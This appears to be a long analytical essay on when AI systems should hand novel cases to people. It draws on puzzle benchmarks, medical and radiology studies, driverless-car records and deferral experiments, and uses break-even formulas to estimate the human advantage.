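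It is also unclear how novel the games still are. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC numbering for colours when solving a puzzle without being given it, so its training data probably contained many ARC puzzles. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to reduce this problem. But developers have been able to study the format since a preview in July 2025, so GPT-6 Astra could have been familiar with a type of game even if the particular game was new to it. This would matter little to someone who wants an agent to solve more puzzles of the same type, but the March scores may be a better warning of how it would do on a different type of task.

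People remain much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt and $5 more for each success. Even if only two in five attempts succeed, each completed game costs less than $40. Since anyone can see whether a game is finished, a company could have several people try each game and still spend less than on the model.

### Medical questions that only look familiar

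A game with no instructions is obviously new, but novelty is harder to notice in a case that looks routine and has one detail that changes the answer. For example, a pupil that doesn't react to light after a blow to the head can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. If the eye is artificial, the lack of reaction isn't evidence of bleeding, but a model that has read hundreds of similar cases may still treat it as such.

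*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim et al., 2025) tested physicians and language models on questions written to exploit this inflexibility. Physicians answered about two thirds correctly, and the models, including OpenAI's o1, did worse. The models were also overconfident, so a system that deferred to physicians only when its model was unsure would not have deferred on many of the questions the model got wrong.

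In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers" and checked that each question still made sense. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust of six models and by about 38 for the least robust. The two models built to reason step by step had the smallest drops. No doctors took the altered test, so the study can't show a human advantage. People also find "none of the other answers" harder than choosing an option they recognise.

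The physicians' lead in the first study is real, but the models they outperformed are now almost two years old. ARC scores have jumped since then, which is a reason to doubt that the lead would be as large today, though puzzles and medical questions differ enough that only a new test with physicians could settle it. A novelty detector would probably miss the altered questions, as it would Meehl's broken leg, because the questions use the same words and format as ordinary ones.

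### Choosing the next experiment

Research is a harder test of how an agent handles something new, since nobody knows the answer in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. To measure judgment, not programming skill, the study had each person or model only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone.

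Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. At least two experts tried each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best expert attempt. The main measure is

computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

where both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the model gets 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

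The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, and the plausible range runs from 1.15, barely ahead of the experts, to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one problem, but excluding it for everyone hardly changed the result. The comparison is demanding for the model because it uses the best of two or more experts, while an agent that asks for help usually gets whichever expert is free. The experts had no AI help with their experiments, which a researcher given such a problem at work would probably have.

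All eight problems came with a score, so the person or model could see after each experiment whether the result had improved. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with this kind of quick feedback. They call the tasks open-ended because each has no single correct solution and leaves plenty of room to improve, but it is always clear which of two solutions is better.

Many tasks don't have checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that do and its performance on open-ended ones. TasteVal doesn't contradict them, because its problems are open-ended in one sense and checkable in another. Two other tests come closer to the open-ended tasks they describe.

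*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The 17-point gap may not reflect better human judgment because, as in the Bonn study of undiagnosed patients, the experts' own opinion counted as the correct answer, so a model with better judgment than theirs would have lost marks for disagreeing. The result does show that models don't yet share experts' views, which is a good reason to ask an expert if the aim is to find out what experts think.

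Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their own jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. The tasks were not designed to be novel, yet the models that did best on unfamiliar games fell short on them. This suggests that novelty is a poor guide to where people are still ahead. Whether an agent can check its own work may be a better guide.

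### A safer driver on average

Driverless cars have an unusually long record to compare with people's. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large enough that the cars would still have fewer injury crashes even if the analysis were off by a good deal.

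In November 2026, several driverless Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

It is tempting to conclude from the first figure that the car should never defer to a person, or from the second that it should defer whenever the road looks strange. Neither follows. An average over millions of miles consists almost entirely of ordinary driving, so it can hide very different results in odd situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and two invented driverless cars each have 18 over the same distance:

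| Driver | Crashes in ordinary driving | Crashes in odd situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Car A | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Car B | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The published average of 82% fewer crashes than people isn't enough to decide whether a self-driving car should hand over control in unusual situations, because two very different cars could have that average. Suppose car A should keep control in those situations, but car B crashes five times as often as people do in them. Car B should then hand over if a person can take control in time.

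The freeway closure has the opposite problem, because it shows that the cars failed in an odd situation but not how often they handle such closures correctly, or how often human drivers, who also drive into roadworks, get them wrong. To estimate the human advantage, somebody would have to count how many self-driving and human-driven cars reached similar closures and how many of each drove in. Injury crashes would be the wrong measure because they exclude cars that enter a closure without hitting anything.

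Even that count would compare the car with a person behind the wheel. In a driverless car, the person who takes over may be a passenger or a remote worker looking at camera images, and remote workers make mistakes too. The car also has to detect that it needs help. A car that tries to drive around a police roadblock may have misclassified it as ordinary stopped traffic, in which case a rule to defer in unusual situations would not have stopped it.

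### What a new task tells an agent

A task looking new is now a weak reason for an agent to trust a person over itself. It is weakest where the agent can easily test its ideas, as in the ARC games or TasteVal. There it makes more sense for the agent to try first and ask for help if it gets stuck. Models on ARC-AGI-3 tended either to work out a game and play it well or to make little progress, and an agent can tell when it has been on the same level for a long time.

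Trial and error only works if mistakes do little harm. Many of the ARC games have an undo button, but a self-driving car approaching a closed freeway can't safely drive in to see what happens. It may also lack time to consult anyone, so the best response could be to slow down and stop somewhere safe, whether or not a person would judge the situation better. An AI agent about to delete a company's files can't safely experiment either, but it can usually wait for an answer.

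An agent that can't check its work has more reason to ask a person, provided the person is good at the task. Physicians did better than the older models on altered medical questions, and Epoch's staff set a standard that current models didn't meet. But members of the public failed to finish more than half of the games they tried. To decide whether to ask, the agent therefore needs to know how good the available person is at the task.

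An agent built on a language model can also misjudge its own ability, because much of its information about AI comes from text written before its training ended. A model trained on articles from April 2026 would have learned that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game and that the best AI scores below 1%. If it relied on those articles in December, it might hand games to people who are less likely than it is to finish them. Its developer could prevent this by giving it recent results on similar tasks, for both the model and the people it can defer to.

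## How accurate people are on the cases handed to them

People who do well on a task in a study may do worse on the cases a system hands to them. Most of the comparisons so far gave people a mixture of easy and hard cases, often in a laboratory and sometimes with only a fraction of a second to look. Deferred cases are a different mixture, and people work on them in different conditions. If a hospital measured its radiologists' accuracy before introducing deferral, that figure may be wrong afterwards.

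### A queue of difficult pictures

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on pictures that a model had deferred. The pictures came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set the cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures show no animal. A model sorted the empty pictures from the rest with 97.2% accuracy, and individual volunteers did so with 96.1%.

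The model gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show an animal. The system defers when the score falls between two limits, which the researchers chose to make the whole system as accurate as possible while deferring about 1% of pictures. The model was right about 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the system was good at finding the pictures the model often got wrong.

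People also misjudged many of the deferred pictures. The researchers showed 80 of them to each of 198 people recruited online. When a picture came with no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were different people from the volunteers who had scored 96.1%, and the researchers had chosen the 80 pictures so that the model got half of them wrong. But even on the pictures the model got right, people scored only 66.3%, and on those it got wrong, they did no better than guessing, at 50.5%.

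The same people would probably have scored about 60% on the full set of deferred pictures, two or three points above the model's 57.7%. The volunteers' 96.1% and the model's 57.7% alone would have suggested a human advantage of 38 points.

The system deferred pictures when the model was uncertain about them, whether or not they were novel. An animal on the horizon is hard for anyone to see, whereas a picture from a new camera might confuse the model but be easy for a person. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about deferral based on uncertainty than about deferral based on novelty.

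### What to tell the person who receives the case

Bondi and colleagues also varied what they told people about the model. Some pictures came with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither. The paper gives exact scores for two of these conditions, and the other two can be calculated from its averages.

| Information shown with the picture | Accuracy |
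|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

A note telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that people took the note as a sign of a hard picture and concentrated more. If so, the benefit might fade in real use. In the experiment, the note set half of the pictures apart from the rest, but someone who receives only deferred cases would see it every time.

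Showing people the model's prediction did harm because they and the model tended to get the same pictures wrong. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, the prediction could lead more of them to give up a correct answer, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points.

Whether the prediction helps overall depends on how often the model is right about the deferred cases. If it is right on a share p of them, and the two effects stay the same size, the change in people's accuracy is

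5.1p − 8.7(1 − p).

This is positive only when p is above about 63%. At the 50% in the experiment, people lose 1.8 points. At the 57.7% in the full set of deferred pictures, they would lose less than 1. A designer who wants to show doctors a model's answer should therefore check the model's accuracy on the cases it defers, which could be below 63% even if its overall accuracy is far higher.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other data, other ways of working or more expert participants. The note about deferral helped both of the specialists in the Serengeti pictures who took the same test, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. On some tasks, hiding the model's answer would be a waste. For example, the rare-disease program PhenoBrain often listed the right disease when physicians hadn't thought of it. A physician could write down a diagnosis first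 and look at the program's list afterwards.

### Relying on the model when it is least reliable

People sometimes rely on a model more when inputs are novel, even though it is less accurate on them, so showing them its answer can do harm. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* reports this result from Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), which studied how people rely on a model when the inputs have changed since its training. Liu and colleagues found the same with short biographies, but not with young defendants.

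The Serengeti experiment offers a possible explanation. Seeing the model's prediction increased people's agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they were confident. People are likely to be unsure about an input that is new to them as well as to the model, and so more inclined to accept the model's answer.

People may also adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts on ordinary cases and outliers, as *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesizes, when they should adjust the outliers more. For example, a shop manager might cut every sales forecast by 10%, even one for a product unlike any in the model's training data.

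*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If a system hands a person a case because it is novel, but displays a confident wrong answer next to it, the person may look less carefully at a case that needs more care.

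Experts can be too accepting as well. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a pupil's mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair one, on average:

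| Mark to check | Marked by "a colleague" | Marked by "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance. They link the effect on harsh marks to how competent and responsible teachers thought the marker was.

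The label mattered less than how poorly the teachers corrected the marks in general. They started 3 points from the fair mark and ended between 1.4 and 1.9 points away, even though they had a list that made the fair mark easy to work out. A wrong answer from a colleague would have misled them almost as much. This is a reason not to show any first answer. However, the teachers were checking a mark in a survey, with only a small charitable donation as an incentive, and might take more care with their own pupils.

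Warnings may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who knew that the AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But a person with a deferred case has to recognise which of the model's answers are wrong, which is harder than noticing that it makes mistakes.

### Why people miss rare things

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when one was present 50% of the time, 16% when one was present 10% of the time, and 30% when one was present 1% of the time.

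Breast screening is closer to the lowest rate, or below it. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American radiologists can expect three or four cancers in every 1,000 women they screen. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise find. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The cases had invented names and arrived slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of mammograms. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

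| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Study session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the study session, all six readers found seven of these cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The signs were therefore visible, and the radiologists had the skill to see them.

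One setting was a clinic and the other a laboratory, so they differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a patient's life is at stake. But interruptions and time pressure might explain some of it. The researchers couldn't run both conditions in the clinic, because clinicians would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

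Most of the effect seems to arise because people become less willing to call something a target when targets are rare, not because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets. When cancer is rare, a radiologist needs stronger signs before recalling a patient and stops searching sooner. In an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists' AUC stayed the same at different rates of disease, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, false alarms should fall as misses rise. They did in Boston, although that difference could be due to chance.

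The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce it, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers, too, are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare. This could be a problem for people who supervise driverless cars, because the better the cars drive, the less often their supervisors see anything go wrong.

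### How deferral changes what is in the queue

Deferral can work against the low-prevalence effect by removing normal cases from a person's queue. Suppose a share r of all cases are abnormal, and the system passes on a share s of the abnormal cases and a share f of the normal ones. The share of abnormal cases in the queue is then

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

This is higher than r only if s is larger than f, meaning that the system is more likely to pass on an abnormal case than a normal one. Three invented systems, each screening 10,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, show how much depends on the reason for deferring:

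| What the system passes on | Cancers in the queue | Other women in the queue | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything suspicious | 32 | 398 | 7.4% |
| Everything from a new machine | 4 | 996 | 0.4% |
| Unclear images, after recalling obvious cancers itself | 4 | 1,992 | 0.2% |

The first system makes cancer about 19 times as common in the radiologist's queue. The second selects cases by novelty alone, and a new machine's images are novel whether or not the woman has cancer, so cancer stays as rare as before. The third handles the obvious cancers without the radiologist, which makes cancer rarer in the queue and could worsen the low-prevalence effect.

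Deferring unclear pictures to people can make targets more common in their queue rather than rarer. The Serengeti system also deferred unclear pictures and classified the ones with obvious animals itself, but pictures with animals were more likely to be unclear than empty ones. Animals appear in about 30% of all the pictures, but in 46% of the deferred ones (603 of 1,297). A novelty detector could have the same effect if disease itself makes an image look strange, as a rare tumour might. If the detector mostly flags new cameras and odd lighting, nearly all the flagged images will be normal, and the people reading them may come to expect that a flagged image has nothing wrong with it.

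A queue with a higher share of cancers also doesn't help radiologists catch the ones that never reach it. If radiologists read all 10,000 mammograms and miss 30% of the cancers, they miss 12. Suppose that with the first system they read only 430 mammograms and miss 12% of the 32 cancers among them, or about 4. The system has already cleared the other 8 women with cancer, so the total missed is still about 12.

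A particular disease can still be rare in a queue full of abnormal cases. A dermatologist who receives 100 strange lesions will expect to find something wrong with many of them, but may see a particular rare tumour only once in several years. The low-prevalence experiments mostly concern a single kind of target, so they are weak evidence of how well people search for any of a hundred rare ones.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely slip in known cases to check the quality of their readers' work. Adding such cases to the deferred queue would measure staff accuracy under the real workload and mix of cases. However, somebody first needs to find suitable cases with confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce for rare diseases.

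### Experts and the unexpected

Experts can miss what is odd about a novel case, though people who hand them one often assume they will notice. The best-known evidence is a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, reviewed in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). In it, 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

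Radiologists don't need to find gorillas in their work, so we might learn little from the experiment about how often they miss medical findings. A later experiment by Williams and colleagues is more worrying. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes, and years of experience made no difference. The mass may have been easier to miss because it lay outside the chest wall, where radiologists don't look for lung nodules.

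What people expect to find seems to matter more. In a study of 60 patients with known lesions on their MRI scans, specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for each missed them in four or five, on average.

Hults and colleagues criticise the design of much of this research. Several studies hid two surprises in the same image, and a person who spots the first may start looking for others. Many studies also tested too few people to compare experts with beginners. People did miss things in these studies, but these flaws make it hard to say why.

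None of these experiments included a model, so they can't show whether humans outperform models. A program trained only to find lung nodules would also have ignored the breast mass. A novelty detector might have flagged that scan, and a radiologist who knew that something was unusual would probably have searched more widely. The reason for the referral could therefore be as useful as the referral itself. A message such as "possible lung nodule" may lead the radiologist to look where the model looked, while "unusual area outside the lungs" would direct them to what the model couldn't interpret. But many detectors produce only a single score for the whole image, so they couldn't supply the second message.

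### The same expert at nine and at noon

A person's accuracy can change within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. That 11-point fall is larger than many of the leads humans had over AI in the medical studies described earlier. In a set of image-labelling records, they also found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. They selected these nine because their accuracy fell, so the examples don't show how common such declines are.

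The rule for deferring needs only a small change to take this into account. If h(x, t) is the probability that the expert is right about case x at time t, the system should defer when

h(x, t) ≥ m(x).

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of reading a certain kind of scan correctly, while a radiologist has an 85% chance at 9 a.m. and a 75% chance at noon. Ignoring the time and expense of consulting the radiologist, the system should send these scans to the radiologist at 9 a.m. and use the model's reading at noon.

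Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick estimate h(x, t) with a network that keeps a running summary of the cases so far and of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on small pictures of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real labellers. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that treated the expert as unchanging over time. With the labellers' real answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

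Most of the improvement came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. This could help hospitals, which often don't learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. They might get much of the benefit from a timetable of when readers tend to tire.

None of these experiments tested novel inputs, and the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time. Real tiredness may reduce accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones, in which case the figures for ordinary pictures understate how much a tired expert's accuracy drops on deferred cases. The researchers also exaggerated the decline in the chest X-ray test to make differences between methods easier to see.

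A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also stops getting the answers that would show the expert has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* addresses this with a system that, with a small probability, picks at random from all the available actions, each equally likely, and learns from the result. The actions include the model's possible answers as well as the experts. With seven possible diagnoses and one doctor, seven out of eight random choices would give the patient a random diagnosis. A hospital would have to limit the random choices to extra consultations, which take time but don't put patients at risk.

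### Losing practice

Doctors who hand most of their work to a model may lose skill, and that loss may last longer than the effects of tiredness. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced a program that points out growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

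The 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of 6 points in a few months would be alarming if the program caused it. Critics have pointed out that the clinics also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the program. Hurried doctors may find fewer growths, and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the program from that of the workload. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the program to point out growths.

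The Polish doctors used a program to help with cases they still handled themselves. Under deferral, they would stop seeing routine cases. They might lose their sense of what a normal image looks like, which they need to recognise a strange one, or they might get better at strange cases by seeing so many. The colonoscopy study can't show which is more likely.

A clinic could guard against the first possibility by continuing to send its doctors some routine cases, and use them to check whether the doctors' accuracy is falling. But most routine cases are normal, so adding them makes abnormal ones rarer in the doctors' queue and therefore easier to miss. Including some old cases with confirmed disease would offset this, but would give the doctors more cases to read.

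## How large the human advantage must be for deferral to pay

Asking a person about a novel case is worthwhile when the person's advantage over the model outweighs the time and money it takes to ask. But a novelty detector also flags some familiar cases by mistake, and the model may be better than the person at those. The human advantage on novel cases must also make up for any losses on the familiar ones.

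### The break-even share

Let q be the share of flagged cases that are truly novel, and A the human advantage on them. Let B be the model's lead on the familiar cases that the detector flags by mistake, and c the cost of asking, measured in mistakes. Deferral gains A on a share q of the flagged cases, loses B on the rest and costs c every time, so the average gain per flagged case is

qA − (1 − q)B − c.

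This is zero when

q = (B + c) / (A + B).

If A and B are both 0.10 (10 percentage points) and c is 0.02, the break-even share is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. If 80% of the detector's flags are correct, deferral gains the equivalent of 4 correct decisions per 100 flagged cases, and if only half are correct, it loses the equivalent of 2.

A + B equals the model's drop in accuracy on novel cases minus the person's, so the formula applies only if novelty lowers the model's accuracy more than the person's. Even then, if c is larger than A, the break-even share is above 1 and no detector is good enough. If the person is also better on familiar cases, by more than c, asking about every case is worthwhile and the detector is unnecessary.

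The value of q, the share of flagged cases that are novel, also depends on how common novel cases are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of novel cases and 5% of familiar ones. If 20% of a clinic's cases are novel, q is 82%, but it falls to 27% if only 2% are novel. It reaches the 60% used in the example when about 8% are novel. A detector's published error rates alone are therefore not enough to tell whether deferral would be worthwhile in a particular clinic.

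### Break-even shares from the skin studies

The table gives A and B, in percentage points, for two of the skin studies described earlier, the 2018 contest and the test by Han and colleagues on patients' own photographs.

| People and pictures | A | B | Break-even share at no cost | Break-even share if c is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, magnified pictures from new sources | −3.6 | 11.4 | None | None |
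| General physicians, poor photographs, first choice | 5.5 | 7.4 | 57% | 73% |
| General physicians, poor photographs, three choices | −7.5 | 18.6 | None | None |
| Dermatologists, teledermatology photographs, first choice | 13.6 | 0.3 | 2% | 17% |

When A is negative, deferral can't improve accuracy, even with a perfect detector. A is negative for the contest pictures, where the comparison is with the three best algorithms, and for the physicians' lists of three diagnoses.

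The last row is rough because it combines results from different dermatologists. Its B comes from hospital photographs, on which the program got 54.5% right and two dermatologists got 54.2%. Even so, the contrast with the general physicians is large. Deferring to dermatologists can still be worthwhile when most of the detector's flags are wrong.

Existing software might only just reach the general physicians' break-even share. Han and colleagues cite a program that rejects half of poor photographs and a fifth of good ones. Of the 1,282 photographs in their test, it would flag about 248 poor ones and 157 good ones, so 61% of the flagged photographs would be poor (q = 61%). Passing the flagged photographs to the physicians would gain about half a correct diagnosis per 100, and counting each consultation as equivalent to 0.005 mistakes would cancel that gain.

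These calculations assume that flagged cases are typical of their group, which they often won't be. A detector tends to flag the strangest novel inputs, including pictures so degraded that people can only guess, which would make A smaller. The familiar cases it flags by mistake are probably odd ones that the model is also less accurate on, which would make B smaller. If B were 3 points instead of 7.4 for the general physicians, their break-even share would fall from 57% to 35%.

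The formula also treats all novel cases as one group, although a person may be much more accurate than the model on rare diseases and less accurate on blurred pictures. And it assumes that people are as accurate on deferred cases as they were in the study that measured them, even though tiredness and rarity affect accuracy.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

So far, every mistake has counted the same, but a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy. Suppose 1,000 flagged lesions include 100 cancers. A model catches 70% of the cancers and clears 95% of the other lesions, so it misses 30 cancers and raises 45 false alarms. A doctor catches 90% of the cancers and clears 85% of the rest, missing 10 cancers and raising 135 false alarms.

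The doctor makes 145 mistakes and the model makes 75, so A is −7 points. But the doctor finds 20 more cancers than the model, while ordering 90 more needless biopsies. Before subtracting the cost of asking, the doctor is the better choice if a missed cancer is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

To put this into the break-even formula, let r be the share of lesions that are cancers, and k the number of needless biopsies that do as much harm as one missed cancer. Measured in needless biopsies, the human advantage is

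A = k × r × (doctor's sensitivity − model's) + (1 − r) × (doctor's specificity − model's).

With k = 20, the example gives 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31, so A is now positive. B and c must be in the same unit.

In the test on patients' photographs, the program was more sensitive than the doctors. The counts below follow from the sensitivities and specificities that Han and colleagues report, with 123 suspected cancers among the 1,282 photographs.

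| Who decides | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm if k is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, sensitive setting | 40 | 267 | 76% | 1,067 |
| Program, strict setting | 68 | 95 | 87% | 1,455 |
| General physicians, first choice | 86 | 107 | 85% | 1,827 |

Using the physicians instead of the program at its sensitive setting would raise accuracy by 9 points but miss 46 more suspected cancers. The program is the better choice if a missed cancer is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The program's results depend heavily on its setting, so a clinic should compare its physicians with the program at the setting it plans to use.

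Doctors' decisions can help set k. A doctor who orders further tests whenever the chance of disease is above 10% accepts up to nine needless follow-ups to avoid one missed disease, so k is 9. To estimate this ratio, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists for both a probability and a follow-up decision. They paid the radiologists $7.50 to $13 for each patient's reading. If a missed disease costs $1,000, one reading costs 0.0075 to 0.013 times as much as a missed disease.

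### Deferring by estimated human advantage

Suppose a person is 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on half of the flagged cases and 10 points less accurate on the other half. Deferring all of them, as a system with only a novelty detector would, gains 5 correct decisions per 100 flagged cases. Deferring only the half on which the person is more accurate gains 10 and requires half as many human reviews. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would select that half if the system could estimate the person's and the model's accuracy well enough.

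On familiar cases, a simple estimate of people's accuracy can show when to defer to them. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement a probability of being true, and 1,501 people judged statements with that probability shown. The researchers then estimated how accurate people were at each probability. At 50%, for example, the AI could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, so the best rule was to give them those statements and let the AI decide the rest.

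The researchers tested this rule and several others on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best rule beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. It sent about 45% of the statements to people, so consulting them prevented about 35 mistakes per 1,000 consultations. Deferral is worthwhile only if preventing 35 mistakes justifies consulting people 1,000 times.

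Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the benefit of delegating to people with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the best rule for GPT-4o delegated 45.5% of them and raised accuracy by 2.3 points over full automation. The best rule for Sol delegated 13.9% and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The average gain per delegated statement fell from about 5 points to about 3. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone.

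The estimates for Sol assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and the small remaining human advantage is uncertain too.

None of this work tested novel inputs. The method needs calibrated AI probabilities, meaning that statements rated 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Designers can correct the probabilities when conditions change slowly, but a new camera or disease can suddenly make them unreliable. A novelty detector would still be useful as a warning that neither the model's confidence nor the estimated human advantage can be trusted. The system then has to choose what to do, and asking a person is only one option.

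### Giving the person the model's answer

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that people often fail to benefit from seeing a model's answer. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

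The average combines two opposite effects, since the AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a disease was absent but did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. For example, a faint shadow that worries a radiologist may also raise the AI's estimate, so treating the two as independent counts the shadow twice.

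The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They used the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the reference diagnosis, so the radiologists may have got credit for mistakes they shared with those specialists. That would make the AI look worse than it is, but it wouldn't easily explain why seeing an uncertain AI prediction made radiologists less accurate.

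A system that defers when its model is uncertain would show people the model's answer in exactly the cases where seeing it did harm in this experiment. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the answer in such cases made almost no difference (0.2 points, which could be chance). These two experiments suggest that little would be lost by hiding the model's answer when it is uncertain.

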